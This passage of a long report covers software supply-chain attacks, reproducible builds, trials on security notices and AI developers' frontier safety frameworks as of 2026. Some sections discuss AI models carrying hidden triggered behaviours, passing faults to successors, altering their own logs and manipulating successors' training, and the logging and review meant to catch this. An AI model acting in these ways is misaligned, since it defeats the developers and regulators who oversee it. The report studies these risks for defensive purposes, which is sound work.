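Both groups were unusually exposed because a tampered Bitcoin program could steal its users' money, and a tampered Tor Browser could reveal its users to governments they had good reason to fear. In a talk, Reproducible Builds (2023) gave "money" and "Edward Snowden" as the answer to how the movement started. Snowden's disclosures made attacks by governments seem much more likely, though they were not about a tampered build. Perry feared malware that would attack the build process and reach millions of machines through a single officially signed update.

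Developers also had a personal reason to make their builds checkable. If anyone can detect a tampered release, attackers have less reason to threaten the engineer who makes it. The Tor Project mentioned this advantage in *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015*.

In August 2013, a Debian developer called Lunar led a session called *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?* (2013), whose stated purpose was protection from targeted attacks. A month later, the first large test found that 24% of 5,240 packages were reproducible. By early 2015, the share was 83% of all packages in Debian's main collection. The volunteers who did this work had some financial support, since the Linux Foundation, the Open Technology Fund and Google helped pay for the 2015 workshop.

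Most companies had less to gain from repeatable builds. They kept their source code secret, so customers couldn't rebuild the programs and had no way to reward a company whose builds were repeatable. Customers would also bear much of the loss from a tampered update. Google ran its own software on a vast scale and would have suffered directly from tampering, and it had required checks on the origin of its internal programs for years before SolarWinds. The same incentives explain why many volunteers who wrote small free packages did nothing, since they would bear little of the loss if an attacker used their packages against strangers.

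### SolarWinds and the order of May 2021

Build tampering had caused incidents before SolarWinds. *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016), a personal blog post, points to a 2009 virus that infected the Delphi compiler. The virus spread through programs built with infected copies but did little other damage. In 2015, tampered copies of Apple's programming tools put unwanted code into apps that reached the App Store.

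The SolarWinds attack was far more serious. The intruders put a program on the company's build system that replaced a source file with an altered one when a build began and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting update as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers received it. The intruders went on to spy on about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. Engineers would have found nothing wrong in the stored source code, but rebuilding the program on a clean machine would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped. SolarWinds later started building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results.

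The attack became public in December 2020. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, which added to the pressure to act. A few days later, on 12 May, President Biden signed an order requiring NIST to write guidance for companies that sell software to the government, including on separate build environments and on provenance, a record of where software came from. In June 2021, Google published SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework based on its internal checks. Under the current version, the lowest level requires a record of how a program was built. At higher levels, the build service must sign the record and protect it from forgery by the software's own developers.

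The order did not bind vendors immediately. Later rules required them to declare that they followed secure practices, with a first deadline of June 2024 for critical software.

| Earlier event | Time to the order, May 2021 | Time to the first vendor deadline, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and Schell's warning, 1974 | 47 years | 50 years |
| Thompson's lecture in print, August 1984 | 37 years | 40 years |
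| Wheeler's first paper, December 2005 | 15 years | 18½ years |
| Delphi virus, August 2009 | 12 years | 15 years |
| Debian's first session, August 2013 | 8 years | 11 years |
| SolarWinds disclosed, December 2020 | 5 months | 3½ years |

Even the last column overstates what the government required. The rules covered only its own suppliers, which had to declare that they complied but didn't have to prove it. As Levsen points out, the US rules of 2021 recommend reproducible builds but don't require them. SLSA doesn't require them either. In January 2026, the White House budget office stopped requiring the declaration and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

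The five-month gap is still strong evidence that the incident mattered, because nothing in the previous 46 years had produced a general rule. Engineers had also spent years working out what a secure build looked like, which made it possible to write guidance quickly.

### Attacks that rebuilding would not have stopped

In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust had hidden a backdoor in it. Freund found the backdoor before it reached most stable versions of Linux.

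Part of the backdoor was in the source code archive that the project released but not in its public code repository. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the archive would have got the same tampered program, so the rebuilt version would have matched the released one perfectly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown a difference, but this check is difficult because archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 2,984 Python packages by Li, Jiang and colleagues, who found that version labels were effective for matching a release to its repository for 85% of the packages. Auditing the other 15% would have meant checking more than 10 million recorded changes, which their matching tool reduced to fewer than 65,000.

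The next large attack was on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintained. It infected more than 500 packages, and a second wave in November affected hundreds more. Rebuilding would not have helped much, since the malicious code was in the published packages. Signed provenance could have shown users that a release hadn't come from the usual build service, but only if they checked.

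GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter logins and shorter-lived credentials about a week after the first wave. It had offered a safer way to publish since July. Like Microsoft with the Windows firewall, GitHub had a control available before the incident and began to require it afterwards.

Attackers continued to use npm in 2026. In June, they uploaded waves of malware to the Arch User Repository, where Arch Linux users share build instructions. The developer kpcyrd reported that every case they had looked at fetched its malware from npm (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

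### How many programs people can check

In May 2026, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that others can't reproduce and older ones that are no longer reproducible. The team can still make exceptions, and it hasn't started removing old packages that fail. Debian's policy had said since 2017 that packages *should* be reproducible. Levsen calls the last step "a political decision and nothing technical". In the announcement, the team credits the long effort of the Reproducible Builds project and mentions no incident.

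Elsewhere the results vary widely. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied Nix, a package collection designed to make builds repeatable. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from the F-Droid store, all of which had been reproducible when F-Droid published them. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the published versions, which is about 78% of the total. Most failures happened because a component was no longer available. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied popular releases on PyPI, the main Python registry. Solarin's study, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarise, looked at Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

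| Software | What was rebuilt | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Packages for the next release, on standard PC processors | 97.2% |
| Nix | Packages, 2024 | Up to 93% |
| F-Droid | App versions that had once been reproducible | About 78% |
| PyPI | Popular releases, with two different tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker | Images from a sample of GitHub projects | 2.7%, or 21.3% after changes to the build setup |

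The low PyPI figures make the situation look worse than it is. Dietrich and his co-authors found that 60% to 79% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the originals when they ignored differences that don't affect what a program does. By PyPI's count, only about 17% of uploads in 2025 came with a signed statement of origin.

These figures measure whether someone could check a program, but few users do. A demonstration from June 2026 shows how a Debian computer can refuse any package that two independent rebuilders haven't confirmed, though this remains an option for enthusiasts. LWN had reported a similar proposal when Debian had only 25,000 packages.

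### Why a trained model is harder to check

Rebuilding a program takes minutes or hours on an ordinary computer. Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can't simply repeat it, and a second run would probably not give the same weights. Engineers can fix training's random choices in advance, but the arithmetic is split among thousands of processors, which can change the order in which numbers are added. The order matters because computers round as they add. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Tiny differences like this can grow over millions of steps. Engineers can make smaller training runs repeat exactly, but this usually slows them down.

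Even if a developer paid for a second training run and the weights matched, a harmful trait that came from the data would be in both copies. The match would show that nobody had tampered with the training run. For a compiler, a match also lets reviewers rely on the source code, which describes what the compiler does. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training program and data, and nobody can work out how the model will behave by reading them.

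Comparing two models' behaviour is less reliable than comparing their bits. Two honestly trained models will answer many questions differently, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. Matching answers on a test prove little either, because one model may have a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Such a trigger can be practically impossible to find by trial and error, as Karger and Schell's 72-bit key shows.

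Thompson's vertical tab example fits the analogy best. The compiler passed on a fact that no longer appeared in its source, much as models passed on hidden traits in the research Gong and colleagues cite. But Thompson had to write code that recognised the next compiler, whereas a model can pass on a trait without anyone planning it.

### What AI developers can still use

Much of an AI system that builds AI is ordinary software. The programs that prepare data, run the training and score the results can have reproducible builds, and a developer can check them even if an AI agent wrote them. After training, the weights are a fixed file, so a developer can sign a digest of that file (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and use it to confirm that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested.

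Outsiders may have to check a training run from a record instead of repeating it. Muto and Suzaki, in a paper summarised in the June report from Reproducible Builds, propose a system that keeps a tamper-evident record of which files a build actually read, so that an outsider can check the process without repeating it. A similar record for a training run could list the data, code and earlier models that went into it. This would help investigators trace an inherited fault, though it would not explain what the model had learned.

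The log should be kept out of the AI system's reach, and preferably out of the company's too. Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol wrote on the Reproducible Builds mailing list in July 2026 that the logging rules in the EU's AI Act require companies to keep records, but not to make it possible for outsiders to verify that the records are unaltered. A regulator then has to trust the company it is auditing.

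Wheeler's use of an unrelated compiler also applies to AI reviewers. If a model checks training code or data that its predecessor produced, the two may share a blind spot. A model from another developer is less likely to share it, but many models learn from similar data, so they are rarely as independent as compilers written by different people. SolarWinds shows the risk of relying on signatures alone. A valid signature on a model would show which company released it, but someone could have tampered with the model before the company signed it.

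## Experiments and company data on what makes organisations act

Case histories can't show what a company would have done without the incident. To identify causes, some researchers have sent security warnings to randomly chosen organisations or studied people's decisions in a laboratory. Others have compared companies over several years in which laws and breaches affected some before others.

### Heartbleed and a randomised warning

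OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. On 7 April 2014, its developers announced a flaw, known as Heartbleed, that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the private key that proves a site's identity. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable.

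All of the 100 most visited sites had patched within 48 hours of the announcement. Google had fixed its own servers on 21 March, the day one of its employees found the flaw, and a few other companies also knew before the public did. Smaller sites took longer, and two days after the announcement 11.5% of encrypted sites among the million most visited were still vulnerable. By 4 June the share had fallen to 3.1%, but it had hardly changed since late April.

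Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic records from four networks and found no attempt to use the flaw before it was announced. The first came less than 22 hours after the announcement. So most operators who patched in the first day or two were responding to a demonstration and a threat, before they knew of any loss.

The researchers ran an experiment with the slow operators. Three weeks after the announcement, they identified more than 4,600 contacts responsible for about 213,000 vulnerable machines and split the contacts at random into two groups. On 28 April, they emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions. The second group served as a comparison until 7 May, when it got the same email.

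After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second. That is a difference of 12.7 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 10 to 15 given the size of the groups. The second group caught up after it received its email, and both levelled off at around 57%.

"Begun to patch" is a generous measure, because it counts a contact who fixed one machine out of hundreds. All 17 recipients who answered a survey had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email came. Most often, the listed machines were still vulnerable because respondents had missed them or did not control them directly. Seventeen friendly respondents are a weak sample, but their answers suggest that the email worked mainly by showing people which machines were still vulnerable, rather than by alerting them to the danger.

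### The repair that few people made

Patching a server stopped new thefts but didn't protect a key that had already been copied. To be safe, an operator also had to create a new key, get a new certificate and revoke the old one. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% patched within a month, but only about 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), which used separate data, reports that site owners had not yet revoked 87% of the vulnerable certificates three weeks after the announcement.

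In 2008, researchers discovered that Debian's version of OpenSSL had been generating keys that an attacker could guess. Operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had fixed the Debian flaw, but they replaced their certificates more slowly after Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that this was because the Debian keys were certainly unsafe, whereas a key exposed to Heartbleed was unsafe only if someone had stolen it.

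The operators in 2014 had clear advice and a cheap remedy, but most still did nothing about a loss that was only possible. This is discouraging for AI that builds AI, because a developer that finds a fault in one model will often know only that later models may have inherited it.

The scare also didn't lead to much preparation for the next flaw. Forward secrecy keeps recorded traffic safe even if an attacker later steals the server's key. It protected 44% of the connections the researchers observed in May 2014, and the share stayed almost the same until August.

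### What a security notice has to contain

People may have been unusually willing to read an email about Heartbleed because it was famous. Other trials have tested notices about less well-known problems.

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports of websites spreading malicious software in autumn 2011. After one day, 32% of the sites whose owners or hosts received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. A notice with a minimal description worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not improve cleanup.

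For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network operators about three security problems. Some operators had industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. Others had apparently forgotten to apply their firewall rules to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The rest ran services that attackers use to flood other networks with traffic. The researchers varied the length and language of the messages and sent some lists of affected operators to national computer emergency teams.

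Detailed messages sent straight to the operators worked best. After two weeks, three times as many operators had fixed at least one industrial system as in the comparison group, and 2.4 times as many had fixed an IPv6 problem. But even the most successful message led no more than 18% of its recipients to act. The IPv6 figure is also less reliable, because the researchers wanted to warn everyone before publishing and so had to use the 25 days before the notices in place of a true control group.

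Almost all of the effect came within a few days. The researchers later wrote again to half of the operators who had not acted, but this made no difference. Messages that went through the American emergency team worked no better than sending nothing, and one foreign team said it had never received the list it was supposed to get.

No version of the message had a measurable effect on the services that attackers use for flooding. Operators had already heard about that problem many times, and they had less to gain from solving it because most of the damage falls on the victims of the flood.

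*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a trial of whether the sender's reputation affects how often infected websites are cleaned up after a report. An individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation sent a total of 480 reports. Detailed reports increased cleanup, but there was no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered. With so few reports in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

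Many warnings never reach anyone who can use them. In another campaign, researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications and could confirm the arrival of only 2,064 (5.8%). When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%.

### When ignoring the warning has a cost

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why notices have had disappointing results. The right person is hard to reach and may have little reason to act. Quarantine addresses both problems by having an internet provider block most of a customer's connection and show a page of repair instructions until the customer has solved the problem.

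A trial with 220 customers of a mid-sized provider tested this on Mirai, a program that takes over cameras, routers and other household devices. Quarantine with a notice removed 92% of the infections within 14 days. An email alone had no observable effect compared with doing nothing. But between 58% and 74% of the infections in the groups without a notice also went away, so quarantine raised the removal rate by roughly 18 to 34 percentage points.

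| Problem | What recipients got | Acted without it | Acted with it | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Detailed email | 26.8% | 39.5% | 8 days |
| Websites spreading malware | Detailed notice | 45% | 62% | 16 days |
| Exposed industrial systems | Detailed email | A third of the notified rate | 18% at most | 14 days |
| Household devices with Mirai | Quarantine and notice | 58–74% | 92% | 14 days |

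Only two of these rows concern a danger that had not yet turned into an incident. The websites and household devices were already infected, although their owners may not have noticed any harm. So the trials with the highest rates of action were those in which something had already gone wrong. They can't show that infection caused the higher rates, because the problems differed in many other ways, including how easy they were to fix.

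A later trial shows how hard it is to persuade organisations to adopt a security control that mostly benefits others. It promoted source address validation, a filter that stops a network from sending out traffic with forged sender addresses. The filter makes attacks on other networks harder but does little for the network that installs it. The researchers tried several communication channels and psychological nudges, but none significantly increased adoption, as Kunreuther and Heal's models would predict. In a survey, some operators said they planned to install the filter and wanted better training and support.

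For AI developers, a report from an outside assessor who can only recommend changes is the nearest equivalent of an email. Giving the assessor power to stop a company from using a model until it fixes a fault is closer to quarantine. The trials support the second arrangement, though an AI company can dispute a finding or lobby against the rule in ways that a household with an infected camera cannot.

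### Managers in a simulated company

The notice trials measured repairs that take minutes or hours. Many security controls take months to build, so a company has to pay for them well before it needs them. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) tested whether experienced managers understand this better than beginners.

In one experiment, cybersecurity professionals from various industries and a comparison group of graduate students ran an imaginary company for five simulated years. Players chose what share of the company's resources to spend on security, and how to divide it among preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. They could not predict when attacks would come.

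In the model behind the game, safe computer systems gradually become vulnerable. The number that do so in each period is S / (b(C + 1)), where S is the number of safe systems, b is the average time a system takes to become vulnerable under the worst practices, and C is the company's ability to prevent attacks. Suppose S is 120 and b is 12 months. With no prevention (C = 0), ten systems become vulnerable each month. The number falls to five if C is 1 and to 2.5 if C is 3. An attack then hits a fraction of the systems that are vulnerable at that moment.

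C grows only through spending over time. A player who starts spending on the day of an attack therefore can't change how many systems are vulnerable that day, and the company stays exposed while its defences build up. In the model, a player who waits for an attack before spending suffers losses from the attack itself and then from the delay in building defences.

Over 1,479 runs of the game, the professionals showed no better understanding of these delays than the students. Both groups made similar mistakes about the uncertainty of attacks, but the professionals were better at learning to invest early when they played again.

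Jalali did not assign experience at random, so the professionals may also have differed from the students in age, motivation or familiarity with business games. Players repeated the game, so the 1,479 runs came from fewer people and are not independent. A lesson learned in a simulation may not last in an office where security competes with other budgets.

Still, the pattern is relevant to spending before a first loss. The professionals improved because they could see a simulated company harmed, restart and try again, whereas a real manager gets only one run. If the result holds outside the laboratory, exercises with simulated incidents could give people some of the experience they would otherwise get from a real one.

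### Why a quiet period feels safe

Running a system every day without trouble and reading a risk estimate are different ways to learn about its risks. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compares the two.

In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa made a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the exact odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money. Twenty-five students in each half faced each choice.

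| Choice | Took the first option after reading the odds | Took the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The top row resembles buying a security control, because a person can accept a small certain cost or risk a large, unlikely loss. The gamble costs 3.2 on average, so paying 3 is slightly better. Most people who read the odds paid, while most who learned them by trying the buttons gambled. The groups were so small that the true gap could be anywhere between about 10 and 62 percentage points, but throughout the table, people who learned by sampling acted as if the rare outcome mattered less than it should.

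The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. In the third problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. Across all the problems, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predict. This is normal in small samples. If 1,000 people each take 20 draws from an option with a 10% chance of a rare event, about 392 will see it once or not at all, although the expected average is two times per person.

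Other researchers objected that sampling error might explain the whole effect, because people weigh what they have seen quite sensibly but have seen too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If people just haven't seen enough, reports of other companies' incidents should correct their judgement. If they discount rare events even when their information is complete, better reporting will help less, and the control may have to be compulsory.

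Later research suggests that a description of a risk loses its influence once people begin to experience the outcomes. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. A person who takes the gamble five times has a 77% chance of losing nothing.

The same could happen to a company that adopts a control because of a published warning. Suppose each new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. A developer that trains 20 of them has about a 67% chance of seeing none. If it sees none, its staff will have watched review and isolation slow down 20 models that caused no serious incident, and they might reasonably feel that the warning was exaggerated. The experiment used students and small sums, and companies have committees and written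 policies partly to resist this kind of drift. But the experiment suggests that adopting a control early isn't enough, because someone also has to maintain it through years without incidents.

### Early and late spending in healthcare

Laboratory studies can't show whether early spending leaves a company better off. Kwon and Johnson (2014) looked for evidence in US healthcare, where organisations hold sensitive records and have had to report large breaches. They classed investments made before a security failure as proactive and those made afterwards as reactive. They used a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how likely a failure is at each moment for an organisation that has not yet had one.

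Security investments made before an incident were associated with lower failure rates and were more cost-effective than those made after one. Outside pressure, such as regulation, also improved security, but organisations gained more from investing early when they chose to than when they had to.

A mandate may encourage managers to buy whatever satisfies an inspector, as happened with the Orange Book's C2 class. But the hospitals being compared may differ in more than when they invested. Those that choose to invest early may also have better managers, more money or more capable technical staff, and any of these could reduce breaches. Those in the reactive group have already failed, so they may have been easier to attack from the start. Hidden breaches could bias the comparison in the other direction, because an organisation with good monitoring discovers failures that a careless one would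 miss.

The finding is compatible with the models in which waiting is rational, because by then hospitals had seen many breaches at similar organisations and had less left to learn by waiting.

### Laws that make companies admit a breach

A law can change how much a company expects to lose from a breach before it has had one. In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and most other states followed over the next few years. Disclosure is embarrassing and expensive, so in theory these laws should lead companies to invest more in preventing breaches.

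Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the laws' staggered dates to estimate their effect on identity theft. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. This comparison controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

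This number could be wrong for several reasons. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a breach letter may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of the benefit. Companies with customers in California also had to obey the Californian law wherever their head office was, so the states without laws were not a clean comparison group. This too would make the estimate too low. Changes that coincided with a state's law, such as better fraud checks by local banks, could bias the estimate either way.

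Even a perfect estimate would not show how much of the reduction came from better security. People who learn that a thief has their data can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, so the law could reduce identity theft even if no company spent more on prevention.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined companies directly, using the age of their web server software as a rough measure of care, since old versions usually contain known flaws. He found that disclosure laws had a modest effect at most. But server software is only one part of a company's defences, and a company might have responded to the laws by encrypting its customer records, which an outsider can't observe. Together, the two studies suggest that disclosure laws helped a little, but that the threat of having to disclose a breach did not greatly change how companies prepared for a first one.

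Publicity can also work without a law. In a field study of eight countries, researchers published rankings of the organisations whose networks sent the most spam, which is often a sign of infected machines. Outgoing spam fell by about 16%. The rankings exposed an existing problem, whereas breach laws expose a company only if it is attacked and detects the attack. This may be why the rankings had a larger effect than breach laws, although the two percentages measure different things.

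### Publishing a flaw to hurry the vendor

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately first. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes this approach, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, as the accepted best practice. This gives the vendor time to write a patch, but a vendor that expects permanent silence has little reason to hurry. Many researchers therefore set a date after which they will publish the flaw. CERT, the response team set up after the Morris worm, has generally allowed 45 days.

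Arora and others (2010) measured how publishing a software flaw affected how soon vendors patched it, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code secret.

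To illustrate a ratio of this size with invented numbers, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of finishing its patch on any given day if the flaw is secret and a 2.5% chance if it is public. Publication would then raise the chance of finishing within 45 days from 36% to 68%, and cut the median time to finish from 69 days to about 27.

Publication was not random. A flaw may become public because attackers are already using it, and the vendor would then hurry even without publication. Researchers may also publish sooner when they know a patch is nearly ready. The estimate controls for severity and other recorded differences but can't remove every such influence. It also measures only how quickly vendors patch, and a rushed patch may be a bad one.

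Publishing a flaw can harm users even when vendors respond faster. The first probe for Heartbleed came less than a day after the flaw was announced, while thousands of operators took weeks to patch. Several operating system makers learned of the flaw only when the public did, so they had no update ready for their users. Durumeric and colleagues blame part of the delay on the hasty, badly coordinated announcement. The best time to publish depends on how fast users can install a patch as well as how fast the vendor can write one.

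### Where the experiments and the company data agree

The experiments are much better than the company data at isolating a cause. When a researcher decides by coin toss who gets an email, a difference between the groups a week later is almost certainly due to the email. But most of these trials lasted two or three weeks and measured a small repair. The company data cover years and include expensive decisions, but they combine the effects of everything that happened in those years. Between 2002 and 2009, companies were reacting simultaneously to new laws, the TJX and Heartland breaches, and the habits of their competitors.

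Despite these differences, the findings on notices and disclosure broadly agree that information leads to action when it names a specific fault and reaches someone who can fix it. A vendor with a published flaw in its own product responded strongly, and so did some operators who received a list of their own machines. A general obligation to disclose future breaches produced a much smaller change, and a vague notice produced no change.

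The studies also agree that most of the response is quick and partial. Operators acted within days of a notice or not at all. After Heartbleed, the number of vulnerable sites nearly stopped falling while millions of people were still reading about the bug. A company that has ignored a detailed warning for a month will probably not respond if the same warning is sent again.

The evidence on deadlines is weaker, because none of these trials compared organisations that were given a deadline with organisations that weren't. Arora and colleagues found that publication makes vendors act faster, so a credible threat of publication probably does too. Quarantine is a little like an expired deadline. Both depend on an outsider who will carry out the threat, and a developer's promise to itself has no such outsider.

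Most of the organisations in these studies already had a fix available. OpenSSL released its patch on the day of the announcement, and the owner of an infected website could delete the malicious files. These studies therefore provide little evidence about controls that nobody has built yet. Telling an AI developer that its agents could alter their own logs might prompt it to start work quickly, but building the control could still take months.

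### A very large first loss

No study here tests how organisations prepare for a first loss that could destroy them. In Hertwig's experiment, the worst possible outcome cost a student 64 cents of the $4.50 they were paid for turning up. Jalali's players could restart after a disaster. Nobody could ethically run a realistic version of either experiment, and people may well be more careful when the stakes are real.

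Company records contain many breaches that cost money but very few that ended a company, and organisations that close after an attack tend to drop out of later data. Comparing states can reveal a 6% reduction in identity theft because the crime is common. The same method could not measure an effect on an event that had never occurred in any state, because every state's count would be zero.

The absence of a large loss is weak evidence that the risk is low. A developer that has trained 20 models without a serious incident can be 95% confident only that the risk per model is below about 14%. Even this assumes that the developer would have noticed an incident and that the next model will be no more dangerous than the first 20.

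## What AI developers had in place before July 2026

Three companies promised controls on automated AI research before the incidents of July 2026. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks rely on capability thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

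Some of the promised safeguards were in daily use by mid-2026. Others were goals, or plans that the companies had not yet written.

### How AI research became a threshold

Google DeepMind (2024) included machine-learning research among the four risk areas in the first version of its safety framework, along with autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The other two companies first focused more broadly on models that act on their own. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher level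 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

OpenAI's first framework covered self-improvement under "model autonomy". Under it, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 the company made self-improvement a separate category, because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo.

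The companies justified these thresholds by what future models might do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to acting on warnings, and says in a footnote that some new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### The wording in mid-2026

The table combines Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was still rating models using the two levels from its 2025 version, High and Critical.

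| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Promised safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Same effect as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
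| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3 on a scale devised by RAND, a US research institute |
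| Google DeepMind, automation | A model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at comparable cost | Security level 4, which the whole field would have to adopt |

None of the three is known to have declared by July 2026 that a model had reached one of these thresholds. Anthropic left the clearest public record. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable successor. These reports are an early control, because Anthropic introduced them before any model had officially reached the threshold.

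Anthropic's second test is about the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. If computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output might produce much less than that. METR's later estimate of 1.9 was therefore close to the threshold of 2, but employees' estimates of their own productivity were weak evidence of whether the company had crossed it.

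In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep AI progress at its usual pace. For example, if progress would have fallen to half that pace without the tools, they would be doubling the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

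This makes sense if the danger is runaway speed, but less sense if it is inherited faults, which depend on how much of the work AI systems do. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It gives AI systems that manipulate the training of their successors as a likely early case. At that threshold, Anthropic mostly promises to describe the models, the monitoring and the remaining risk in its reports.

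Several of the thresholds are also reached late. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies once AI progress has already sped up. OpenAI's second test for Critical requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, and three such months would contain 15 months of progress at the old pace. Both companies also have earlier signals. OpenAI would halt for a superhuman research agent, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered before a model reaches the level itself.

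The safeguards are also uneven. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's table of thresholds requires only security controls. At the High level for cyber, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on such safeguards as a "potential response" for any High model that can act alone for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A halt is a sensible default in that situation, but OpenAI would then have to design the hardest safeguards under pressure. None of the three frameworks contains a waiting period.

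### RAND's five levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. It covers 38 kinds of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government agencies, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, explained the five levels in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The middle column below follows his description.

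| Level | Attacks that the security should stop | Where the frameworks use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random attempts by individuals | Nowhere |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware | Google DeepMind recommends slightly more than this for biology, cyber and manipulation |
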